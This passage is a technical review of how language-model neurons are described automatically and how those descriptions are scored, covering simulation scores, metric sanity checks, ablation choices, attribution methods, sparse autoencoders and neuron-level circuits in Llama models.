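A short description of a neuron, such as "responds to legal text", is easier to use than a list of examples, a table of statistics or a weight vector. Researchers can also test it, because an accurate description should let someone predict which new texts will activate the neuron. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write and test these descriptions, which makes it practical to label every neuron in a model.

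### A writer and a simulator

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) and applied it to all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. They ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through the model and, for each neuron, took the five that activated it most. They rescaled the activations from 0 to 10 and showed GPT-4 every token in those five excerpts with its rescaled activation. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

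To score the description, they used GPT-4 again as a simulator. The simulator receives the description and a text, but no activations, and assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 10 at every token. The predicted activation is the expected value:

$$\hat m_t=\sum_{k=0}^{10}k\,P_t(k)$$

For example, if the simulator assigns a probability of 60% to 0 and 40% to 5, the prediction is 2. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations over all tokens in the test texts. Some of these texts activate the neuron strongly, and others are random. A score of 1 means that the predicted and true activations have a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten doesn't change the correlation, so the neuron's arbitrary scale doesn't affect the score.

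Most scores were low. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 0.151, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations. According to *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons*, only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) scored above 0.7. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which announced the work, called the descriptions imperfect. A low score could mean that GPT-4 wrote a bad description, that it simulated a good one badly, or that no short description covers what the neuron does.

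### Descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

Choi and colleagues studied neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because the model's neurons are gated, the researchers separately collected the texts with the most negative and most positive activations and wrote a description for each set. For one neuron, the most negative texts mention Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, while the most positive mention the "east coast" and the "eastern sierra".

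The main improvement was to write many descriptions and keep the best. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini was given 10 to 20 top texts with the strongly activating tokens highlighted, and it wrote 25 candidates. A simulator then scored each candidate on other texts. In an example from layer 31, the top texts included a stock-market notice in capitals, a passage of Russian and one of Italian. Of the five candidates shown, one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" and scored 0.86, while the others scored 0.28 or less. A person looking for a shared topic in those texts would probably have missed the repeated fragments.

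Simulating with a large prompted model would have cost too much, so Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama to predict the 0-to-10 values directly. The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who could also use the simulator's scores to revise. But the expert tried about three descriptions per neuron and the automatic method tried 25, and more attempts raise the best score. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions. When Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions with a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama, the automatic ones averaged 0.38 and the expert's 0.34. Changing the simulator lowered both averages by more than the gap between them, so the difference between 0.61 and the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL doesn't show that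 Llama's neurons are easier to describe.

Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between wording and activations that a human reader would not recognise. They also acknowledge that the scores mostly concern top-activating texts. Some neurons with "bible" in their descriptions were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) still used the method in *NeuronScope* to produce the descriptions that they compared with their own.

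### What a score assumes about the activation

Researchers must decide how to represent a neuron's activations before they can score a description of the neuron. Some treat the neuron as either active or inactive, using a threshold such as zero. Others count only the top few per cent of activations as active, and still others keep the real values.

With the first two representations, they can ask how well the description predicts whether the neuron is active:

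$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{active and described}}{\text{active}},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{active and described}}{\text{described}}$$

An input is "described" if it fits the description. Low precision means that the description is too broad, and low recall means that it misses some inputs that activate the neuron. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

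Suppose a neuron's activations on ten tokens are 8, 7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and its description fits only the first two tokens:

| Representation | Tokens counted as active | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Active if above 0 | 6 | F1 = 0.50 |
| Active if in the top 20% | 2 | F1 = 1.00 |
| Real value | No cut-off | Correlation = 0.98 |

The description's score is mediocre, perfect or nearly perfect, depending on the representation. The perfect and nearly perfect scores give little weight to the four activations of 1. That would be reasonable only if weak activations had little effect, but Oikarinen and Weng found otherwise.

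Even the real activation values of a gated neuron don't show the separate signs of its gate and linear input. A description of OLMo-7B's "again" neuron based on the texts with its strongest positive activations would miss the texts about "again", even if a simulator accurately predicted the activations on those strongest texts.

### A perfect score on the top examples

Neurons A and B, the invented pair from the corpus of 20 million tokens, show what happens when people judge only the top examples. All 16 of each neuron's top texts are contracts, so a rater would agree that "legal text" describes every one of them. Counting all tokens, with any activation above zero as active, gives a different result:

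| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Active, legal text | 9,500 | 120,000 |
| Active, other text | 500 | 3,880,000 |
| Inactive, legal text | 190,500 | 80,000 |
| Inactive, other text | 19,799,500 | 15,920,000 |
| **Top 16 examples that fit** | **100%** | **100%** |
| Recall | 95% | 3% |
| Precision | 5% | 60% |
| F1 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Correlation (active = 1, inactive = 0) | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 80% |

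"Legal text" is too broad a description for neuron A, which is inactive on 95% of legal tokens. For neuron B, it misses 97% of the tokens on which the neuron is active. The perfect score on the top examples is a recall score that counts only the top 16 texts as active. Counting every token with activation above zero lowers neuron B's recall from 100% to 3%.

Accuracy, by contrast, overstates how good the description is. It reaches 99% for neuron A because nearly all tokens are not legal text and don't activate the neuron, and any description of something rare would correctly predict no activation on almost all of them.

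### Two sanity checks for the metrics

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that nearly all existing tests of descriptions compare two lists of numbers. One list contains the neuron's activation on each input. The other contains ratings of how well each input fits the description, and comes from a human rater, a labelled dataset or a model such as the simulator. A metric turns the two lists into a score. Researchers choose the metric, the source of the second list, whether to score whole inputs or single tokens, and which dataset to use.

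Oikarinen and colleagues used this common form to compare 18 metrics from research on image and language models. They also used it to prove that asking people whether a description fits the most activating inputs measures only recall. Their example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" is too broad, but it gets perfect recall, as does the correct description, "pet". Precision has the opposite weakness, since "dog" and "cat" also get perfect scores despite being too narrow.

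To test the metrics, Oikarinen and colleagues started from the correct labels for a neuron and damaged them in two ways. The Missing Labels Test removes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates a description that is too specific. The Extra Labels Test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which imitates a description that is too general. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in every version of the tests.

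The effect is easy to calculate for a neuron that has an activation of 1 on 10 of 10,000 inputs and 0 on the others. The middle columns below are for this example, and the last column gives the published result:

| Metric | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels | Result in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 | Fails with extra labels |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 | Fails with extra labels |
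| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | Fails with missing labels |
| Difference of means | 0.9995 | 0.5 | Fails with missing labels |
| AUROC, ranking inputs by activation | 0.9997 | 0.75 | Fails with missing labels |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | Fails both |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Passes |
| Intersection over union | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passes |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | Passes |

Every metric starts at 1 for the correct labels. Most failures occur because the concept is rare. When 9,990 inputs are unrelated to the neuron, five or ten wrong labels barely change a metric that gives those inputs much weight. For concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall could detect the extra labels.

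Cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve were the only other metrics that passed. Passing is a minimum requirement, and Oikarinen and colleagues still have reservations about cosine similarity because it depends heavily on a neuron's average activation.

The next test used neurons whose function is known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. Each metric scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept, and the test measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest. Correlation did best, at 0.88, where random guessing gets about 0. Recall got 0.67, and Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, got 0.09.

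### Why mixing top and random texts doesn't fix the problem

Bills et al. and Choi et al. both used correlation, which passes the tests, but they calculated it on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. Oikarinen et al. tested correlation on such a mixture, with 25 texts of each kind. It failed the Extra Labels Test, where the score fell for only 60% of neurons, and it got 0.66 on the neurons with known functions.

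Choi and colleagues used 5 random texts alongside 20 top texts to penalise broad descriptions. If 1% of texts are legal, there is a 95% chance ($0.99^5$) that none of the five random texts is legal, so they usually can't reveal that neuron A ignores most legal text. Scoring every token separately helps a little, because the top texts also contain tokens where the neuron is inactive.

This protection fails when the description gets the word right but its context wrong. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the description mentions only "stop", a simulator that marks every "stop" will still get a high correlation, because in the top texts the word always follows "don't" or "won't". Texts like "the bus stop" would expose the mistake, but a random sample of five is unlikely to contain one.

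### Asking people about the whole range

The alternative is to judge inputs from the whole range of activations. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025; later renamed *Beyond Top Activations*, 2026) did this for image classifiers with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Labelling a full dataset for one description would have cost about $600, and a small random sample would often contain no examples of the concept.

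They solved this with importance sampling, showing raters an image more often if it was likely to affect the correlation. They judged this by the neuron's activation and an automatic guess at whether the concept was present. They then corrected for the uneven sampling, so that an image 30 times as likely to appear as in a uniform sample, for example, counted for a thirtieth as much. This reached the same accuracy with about 30 times fewer labels.

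The other difficulty was that raters gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If a concept is present in 50 of 50,000 images, a single rater who labelled them all would correctly mark about 44 and wrongly mark about 6,500. A majority vote among three raters reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The researchers instead used Bayes' rule, starting from a low probability that the concept is present. With a starting value of 1%, two yes votes out of three raise the probability to only 6%, and three out of three raise it to 75%.

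Together, the two techniques reduced the cost of the study from an estimated $108,000 to $720. With 180 images per neuron and three raters for each, the expected error in a correlation was still 20–25%, so small differences between individual descriptions mean little. Across two vision models, the best descriptions were the weighted sums of concepts that Oikarinen and Weng had proposed, which did better than descriptions written by language models. Oikarinen and Weng also worked on this evaluation, so an independent replication would be valuable, as would a version for text.

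### Making new inputs from the description

Researchers can also generate inputs that fit a description and check whether the neuron activates. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu et al., 2026) does this with an image generator. For one neuron, the images that activated it most led to two descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The neuron activated on 26% of the images generated from "small round beards" and 98% of those generated from "curly dense coat", so the test rejected "small round beards", which had looked plausible.

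Such a test doesn't depend on the original dataset containing the right examples. But it measures precision, so a description can pass while covering only a small part of what the neuron responds to. Avrahamy and colleagues' first test of ROTATE, which also used texts written to fit a description, has a similar weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that a generated dataset always has missing labels, because an image made for one description may also fit other descriptions it wasn't labeled with.

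### From description to causal effect

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. One of their two tests, which they call the observational mode, checked whether a neuron activates on the strings that its description picks out. For the 0.6% of neurons whose descriptions GPT-4 scored highest, they found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. At those rates, for every 100 strings that fit a description, the neuron would activate on 64, and on another 64 strings that the description doesn't cover. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the gap between these results and the high original scores to the mixture of top-activating and random texts used to compute those scores.

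In the intervention mode, Huang and colleagues tested whether the neuron was a causal mediator of the concept, meaning that the concept affects the model's behaviour through that neuron. They found no evidence that it was.

A better description of the inputs might not have changed this. GPT-4 had been given only what activates each neuron, not what the neuron writes. For a neuron like OLMo-7B's 29.10900, which responds to "today" but promotes "these", a description of the inputs could have perfect precision and recall and still lead a researcher to look at the wrong words when predicting the effect of switching the neuron off. Many neurons may also carry a concept together, so that none has a visible effect alone. The null result therefore doesn't show that the neurons are useless, but it does mean that a high simulation score is not evidence of a causal role.

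### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single description fits a polysemantic neuron poorly. If a neuron responds equally often to cats and cars, the description "cats" can have perfect precision but only 50% recall, and a phrase vague enough to cover both will probably include many things the neuron doesn't respond to.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf and colleagues (2025) write several descriptions per neuron. A description score measures how well each concept fits the neuron's activations, with a control dataset for comparison. A polysemanticity score is higher when the concepts have lower cosine similarity to one another. For neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, the descriptions include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. Kopf and colleagues conclude that individual features often represent highly diverse concepts.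 But an incorrect description also makes a list look diverse, so the polysemanticity score is reliable only if the descriptions are accurate.

NeuronScope builds its descriptions in stages. GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions from the top texts and splits them into single conditions. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording, and each group supplies one description. GPT-4o then rewrites that description up to five times, proposing eight versions in each round and keeping the one with the highest simulation score. Liu, Miao and colleagues tested 200 neurons in each of four layers per model:

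| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting raised the score in every layer, by 0.05 to 0.10. The only numerical baseline is NeuronScope without rewriting, so these results show that rewriting helps, but not that several descriptions predict activations better than one. Choosing the best of many versions also favours those that happen to suit the test texts. Choi and colleagues measured this effect for their 25 candidates and found that scores fell by about 0.04 on new texts.

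The number of descriptions is weak evidence of how many meanings a neuron has. The researchers chose the neurons that were active most often, which may be more polysemantic than usual, and some of the descriptions overlap. For neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama, Choi and colleagues' method gives a single description, which lists American towns such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often mentioned with a university. NeuronScope gives three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. These look like one theme at three levels of generality. The last is probably too broad, and the simulation score is poor at detecting overly broad descriptions. For neuron 8893 in the same layer, three of the six final descriptions concern the "#" sign or the start of a comment in code.

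### The same scores from random weights

All of these tests check whether a description predicts activations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether good predictions show that a model has learned anything. They compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with copies that had randomised weights. Some copies had every weight replaced with random noise of the same mean and variance, while others kept the trained token vectors. The comparison also included Pythia's weights from before training.

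Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of each version and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama describe 100 learned features per autoencoder, rather than MLP neurons. They scored the descriptions with two methods from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) that take less compute than simulation. In detection, a language model reads the description and picks out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. Heap and colleagues measured the results with AUROC.

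In many settings, the randomised models scored about as well as the trained ones. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers. The tests can produce low scores, since a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred scored near chance. The randomised versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear difference between random and trained weights.

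This is probably because a random network still processes the same token in a similar way each time, and a feature that activates on one particular word is easy to describe correctly. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In the trained models the spread grew with depth, which suggests more abstract features. In the randomised models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens, but the description scores didn't reflect this difference.

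Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't guarantee that a method has found features the model learned and uses in its computations, though they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They recommend routinely including randomised models as a baseline and measuring abstractness separately. The BERT study's random directions provided a similar baseline for human readers, and annotators found patterns in them as often as in real coordinates. Choi and colleagues compared the scores of their Llama neuron descriptions with a human expert's, but not with those for a randomised Llama.

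## Interventions and the comparison with learned sparse features

A neuron can fire strongly without affecting the model's answer. To measure a neuron's effect, researchers replace its activation while the model runs and compare the outputs. They can use similar tests to compare neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed because they found that single neurons often respond to unrelated inputs and are hard to interpret.

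### Top activations and top contributions

Earlier tools for inspecting a prediction listed the neurons with the highest activations, if they listed neurons at all. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) instead lists the neurons that contributed most to the MLP's update at that step. Tufanov and colleagues argue that many components are dormant on most inputs, so researchers should examine a neuron on the inputs where it contributes.

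An example with two invented neurons shows how much the lists can differ. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and only neurons A and B write to it. A neuron in the next layer reads only the first coordinate and applies Swish. We want to know what drives its output, $\mathrm{Swish}(2.6)=2.42$.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 6 | 2 |
| Output vector | (0.1, 1) | (1, 0) |
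| Length of the vector it writes | 6.03 | 2 |
| Amount it adds to the later neuron's input | 0.6 | 2 |
| Fall in the later neuron's output if set to zero | 0.66 | 2.03 |

Neuron A has three times neuron B's activation and writes a vector three times as long, but its effect on the later neuron is only a third of B's because the later neuron barely responds to the direction in which A writes. Unlike activations, these effects don't depend on a neuron's arbitrary scale or sign.

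### What counts as "off"

Researchers who ablate a neuron have to choose a replacement value, and the choice determines what the experiment removes. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over some dataset, and resampling uses its activation on another input.

Suppose a neuron averages 1 on general text. On the sentences of a grammar task, it has an activation of 7 after plural subjects and 3 after singular ones. The current subject is plural:

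| Replacement | New value | Change | What the change removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −7 | Everything the neuron writes |
| Mean over general text | 1 | −6 | Whatever sets this sentence apart from general text |
| Mean over the task's sentences, half of them singular | 5 | −2 | Information about the subject's number |
| Value from the matching singular sentence | 3 | −4 | The plural signal, with a singular one in its place |

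A large effect under zero ablation could therefore come entirely from the constant part of the activation. Replacing the activation with its average over the task's own sentences can instead hide an effect. If a neuron has the same activation on all of them, perhaps because it signals that a verb comes next, the replacement changes nothing and the neuron appears not to matter.

The replacement can also damage the model by giving later layers a combination of values they never normally receive. For example, a neuron that is 0 on 90% of tokens and 5 on the rest has a mean of 0.5, a value it never takes. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama propose peak ablation, which uses the neuron's most common value instead. They reason that any constant removes the same information, so the constant that harms the model least adds the least noise.

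Replacing the activations of a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B reduced the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct. It fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation, 48.0% with zero ablation, and between 18% and 27% with activations taken from random text. The random text was unusually disruptive, though, and activations from a closely matched sentence might do much less damage. The ranking also varied between models. Peak, mean and zero ablation didn't differ significantly in an image model, and zero ablation did best in RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) once 90% of the neurons were ablated. These results may not carry over to MLP neurons, because the units tested are coordinates of attention value vectors, whose axes are arbitrary.

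Redundancy is a problem whichever replacement value is used. If two neurons supply the same information and later layers need only one of them, ablating either one alone changes nothing.

### Integrated gradients and RelP

Ablating Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 MLP neurons one at a time, at every position of a ten-token sentence, would take more than four million runs. Researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how fast an output changes as an activation changes. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all neurons.

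Let $m$ be the output of interest, $v(x)$ a neuron's activation on the input, $v'$ its replacement value and $\Delta v=v(x)-v'$. The simplest estimate is $\Delta v$ times the gradient, but the gradient can change along the way from $v'$ to $v(x)$. Integrated gradients (IG) averages it over that path:

$$\mathrm{IG}(v)=\Delta v\int_0^1\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v=v'+\alpha\Delta v}d\alpha$$

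If only one neuron's activation changes, the integral equals the exact effect of replacing that activation. In practice, the scores are estimates, because researchers approximate the integral with a small number of steps and change many neurons together so that a few backward passes can cover them all.

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs one backward pass. It calculates the gradient in a simplified copy of the model, in which some quantities stay fixed at their values on the current input:

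$$\mathrm{RelP}(v)=\Delta v\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{simplified}}}{\partial v}$$

RelP fixes the attention weights, the factor normalisation divides by, and the sigmoid in Swish, so $\mathrm{Swish}(z)=z\,\sigma(z)$ becomes $z$ times a constant. With the sigmoid fixed at $s$, a gated neuron's activation $\mathrm{Swish}(g)\,u$ becomes $s\,g\,u$. Both $g$ and $u$ depend on the input, and crediting each with the full product would count the activation twice, so RelP halves the gradient at this multiplication.

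For neurons A and B, with zero as the replacement value, the methods give:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (exact) | 0.66 | 2.03 | 2.69 |
| Activation times ordinary gradient | 0.66 | 2.20 | 2.86 |
| RelP | 0.56 | 1.86 | 2.42 |

All three rank B first. RelP's scores differ from the true ablation effects, but they add up to the output of 2.42, so they are easy to interpret as shares of it. The ordinary gradient can fail badly at Swish's lowest point, near −1.28. The gradient is zero there, so every neuron feeding into the Swish would score zero, even if removing that neuron changed the output.

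*RelP* (2025) compares these estimates with real replacements on 100 prompts in each of eight models. RelP's scores correlated with the real effects more closely than ordinary gradient estimates did, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues found that RelP only matched a simple gradient method's average score on another benchmark, which scores whole attention heads and MLPs. RelP also holds the attention weights fixed, so its scores omit any effect a neuron has by changing where a later head attends.

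### How learned dictionaries rewrite activations

The alternative to scoring neurons is to replace them with other units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on 8 billion of the layer's activation vectors to rewrite the 512 activations as 4,096 features. With $x$ as the vector of activations, the autoencoder computes

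$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat x=b_d+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second rewards using few features at a time.

In the earlier layer of three neurons, the activations were $(2,2,0)$ for French text and $(2,0,2)$ for chess. A dictionary with the directions $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, each scaled to length 1, would describe either input with one active feature instead of two active neurons, and that feature would have an obvious name.

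Bricken and colleagues argued that the typical feature in their dictionary was interpretable and that features were a more monosemantic unit of analysis than neurons. In detailed case studies, they described several features that had specific causal effects and did not correspond to any single neuron. Their work was an influential argument for moving away from neurons, though the evidence came from a very small ReLU model.

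An SAE splits up a vector the model has already computed, and doesn't show how an MLP produced it. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, so researchers can use it to trace a computation through the layer. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, compared the two at matched sparsity and found that transcoders were as accurate as SAEs or modestly better. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both on a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and its vectors had a 53% higher average cosine similarity to the true ones.

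### Objections to learned features

A dictionary only approximates a layer's activations. In the three-neuron layer, equal parts of French and chess gave $(2,0,0)$. The two-feature dictionary can get no closer than $(1.33,0.67,0.67)$, which leaves a third of the vector's squared length unexplained. Adding $(1,0,0)$ to the dictionary would remove the error, but then "French and chess together" would look like a third concept. In a real model, the unexplained part can still affect the output, even though it has no description.

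Dictionaries of different sizes also divide concepts differently. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one, as when a punctuation feature splits into separate features for commas and full stops. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. For example, the Gemma feature for words beginning with S doesn't fire on "short".

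The features also depend on the training run. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose showing that SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts learn mostly different features. Neurons have none of these problems because they are part of the model, but they may each mix so many concepts that a researcher needs far more of them to explain a behaviour.

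### Subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora et al., ICML 2026) addresses this question with a standard grammar benchmark. Given a fragment such as "The secretaries near the cars", the model should score "have" higher than "has". The measure $m$ is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one. Each of the four sentence templates has 300 sentence pairs for finding the important units and 40 for testing.

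A circuit $C$ is the set of units with the highest attribution scores. To test it, Arora and colleagues mean-ablate every other unit of the same type. They also do the reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest, $\bar C$. If $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every unit ablated,

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

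Suppose the difference in scores is 4 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 and the rest of the model alone gives 0.2, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness is 0, even though the name "completeness" suggests that higher is better.

Using MLP activations instead of MLP outputs made neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, but when neurons were scored with integrated gradients, the circuits were still somewhat larger than those built from SAE features. Scoring with RelP closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This count treats one neuron at two token positions as two units, so the 200 come from more than two million candidates.

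The advantage over MLP outputs also held without paired sentences, with zero ablation, and in two Gemma 2 models. In the smaller Gemma model, an SAE with four times as many features did not produce noticeably smaller circuits.

The claim that neurons match SAEs has narrower support. It rests on one kind of task with rigid templates, and on existing SAEs trained on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues had trained their SAEs on the MLP's hidden activations, where Arora and colleagues found that neurons work best. A better SAE trained on those activations might need fewer features. However, the comparison favored SAEs in one respect, because a circuit could include the entire reconstruction error as a single unit.

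The connections were less sparse than the neurons. Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons to get above 80% faithfulness. A diagram with that many connections would be unreadable, even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Researchers at Anthropic had found an intermediate "Texas" step in a different model, using features from cross-layer transcoders, which can write to several later layers. Arora and colleagues wanted to see whether they could find the same step using plain neurons.

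They measured each neuron's RelP contribution to the model's five highest next-token scores and kept the 257 neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total. They then hand-picked 23 whose descriptions looked meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

The groups were tested by multiplying each one's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the changes fit the labels. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. The single neuron that could switch most of the 50 answers from the capital to the state belongs to the "say a capital" group.

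This is good evidence that the model uses "Texas" as an intermediate step and that a few neurons represent much of it, but weaker evidence about the circuit as a whole. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons, less than a tenth of those traced, using descriptions that Choi and colleagues had written for another purpose. Arora and colleagues also chose a separate factor for each group, and a factor of −4 can push activations far outside their normal range.

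They excluded another 12 neurons, which were always active and appeared in the circuits for every dataset. These neurons score highly partly because this part of the study had no paired prompts, so the method used zero as the replacement value for "off". A neuron with a large constant activation therefore gets a large score even if it never varies. Excluding them makes sense for finding what is specific to Dallas, but the model may still need them to produce any answer.

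### A small circuit can contain unreadable neurons

A circuit is sparse if a task needs only a few units, and a neuron is interpretable if its activations or effects fit a short description. Neither property guarantees the other. Suppose we rotated a layer's activations so that one axis pointed along the direction that best separates singular from plural subjects. The subject-verb agreement circuit in that layer might shrink to a single unit, but that unit could respond to many unrelated things in other texts.

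The Austin circuit contains mixed neurons of this kind. One neuron in the "say Austin" group has a description about words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Both help the model answer this question, but neither is specific to Austin or Dallas.

Addition provides clearer cases. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. For every digit, they found a neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. One neuron, whose description mentions the word "and" before lists, separated answers ending in 1 from the rest almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). Another, whose description is about years in texts on American presidents, tracked answers ending in 7.

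Both descriptions may be accurate for ordinary text. They are based on the texts that activate the neurons most, and sums are rare in ordinary text. A researcher who searched the descriptions for "arithmetic" would miss both neurons, even though their roles in these problems are among the easiest to state.

### ADAG: describing neurons by what they do

A follow-up by the same group automates the steps that had depended on hand-picking and old descriptions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe a neuron by two lists. Its input attribution shows how much each token in the prompt contributed to its activation, and its output contribution shows how much it raised or lowered each candidate answer:

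$$x_i\cdot\frac{\partial m_j}{\partial x_i},\qquad m_j\cdot\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}_k}{\partial m_j}$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for token $i$, $m_j$ the neuron's activation and $\text{logit}_k$ the score of answer $k$.

These lists cover the whole prompt, whereas researchers usually read top examples and vocabulary projections only around the token where the neuron fires. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Neurons can also affect predictions at later positions. More than half of the time, the neuron in the earliest layer that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position than the prediction itself.

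ADAG groups neurons with similar lists, and language models then write and score descriptions of each group. On eight groups from the Austin circuit, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored about as well as a human expert's (0.77 versus 0.78), and the automatic descriptions of outputs scored better (0.81 versus 0.65). The automatic method chose the best of 20 attempts, and the judge was also a language model, so the gap on outputs may overstate the method's advantage.

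With the neurons sorted into 64 groups, the full pipeline again found the intermediate step. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the "Dallas Texas" group to zero reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Setting a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Most of the other groups had little effect on their own. The groups are less distinct than their labels suggest, scoring 0.19 on a measure where 0 means overlapping clusters and 1 means perfectly separate ones. A person still chose the number of groups.

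Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes gets the model to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Their judge rated 28% of the answers harmful. Zeroing 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, so these neurons normally help prevent the bad advice. Doubling the activations of a group that responds to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Zeroing the first group also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Each figure comes from 50 answers to one prompt.

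### Many transcoder features are copies of neurons

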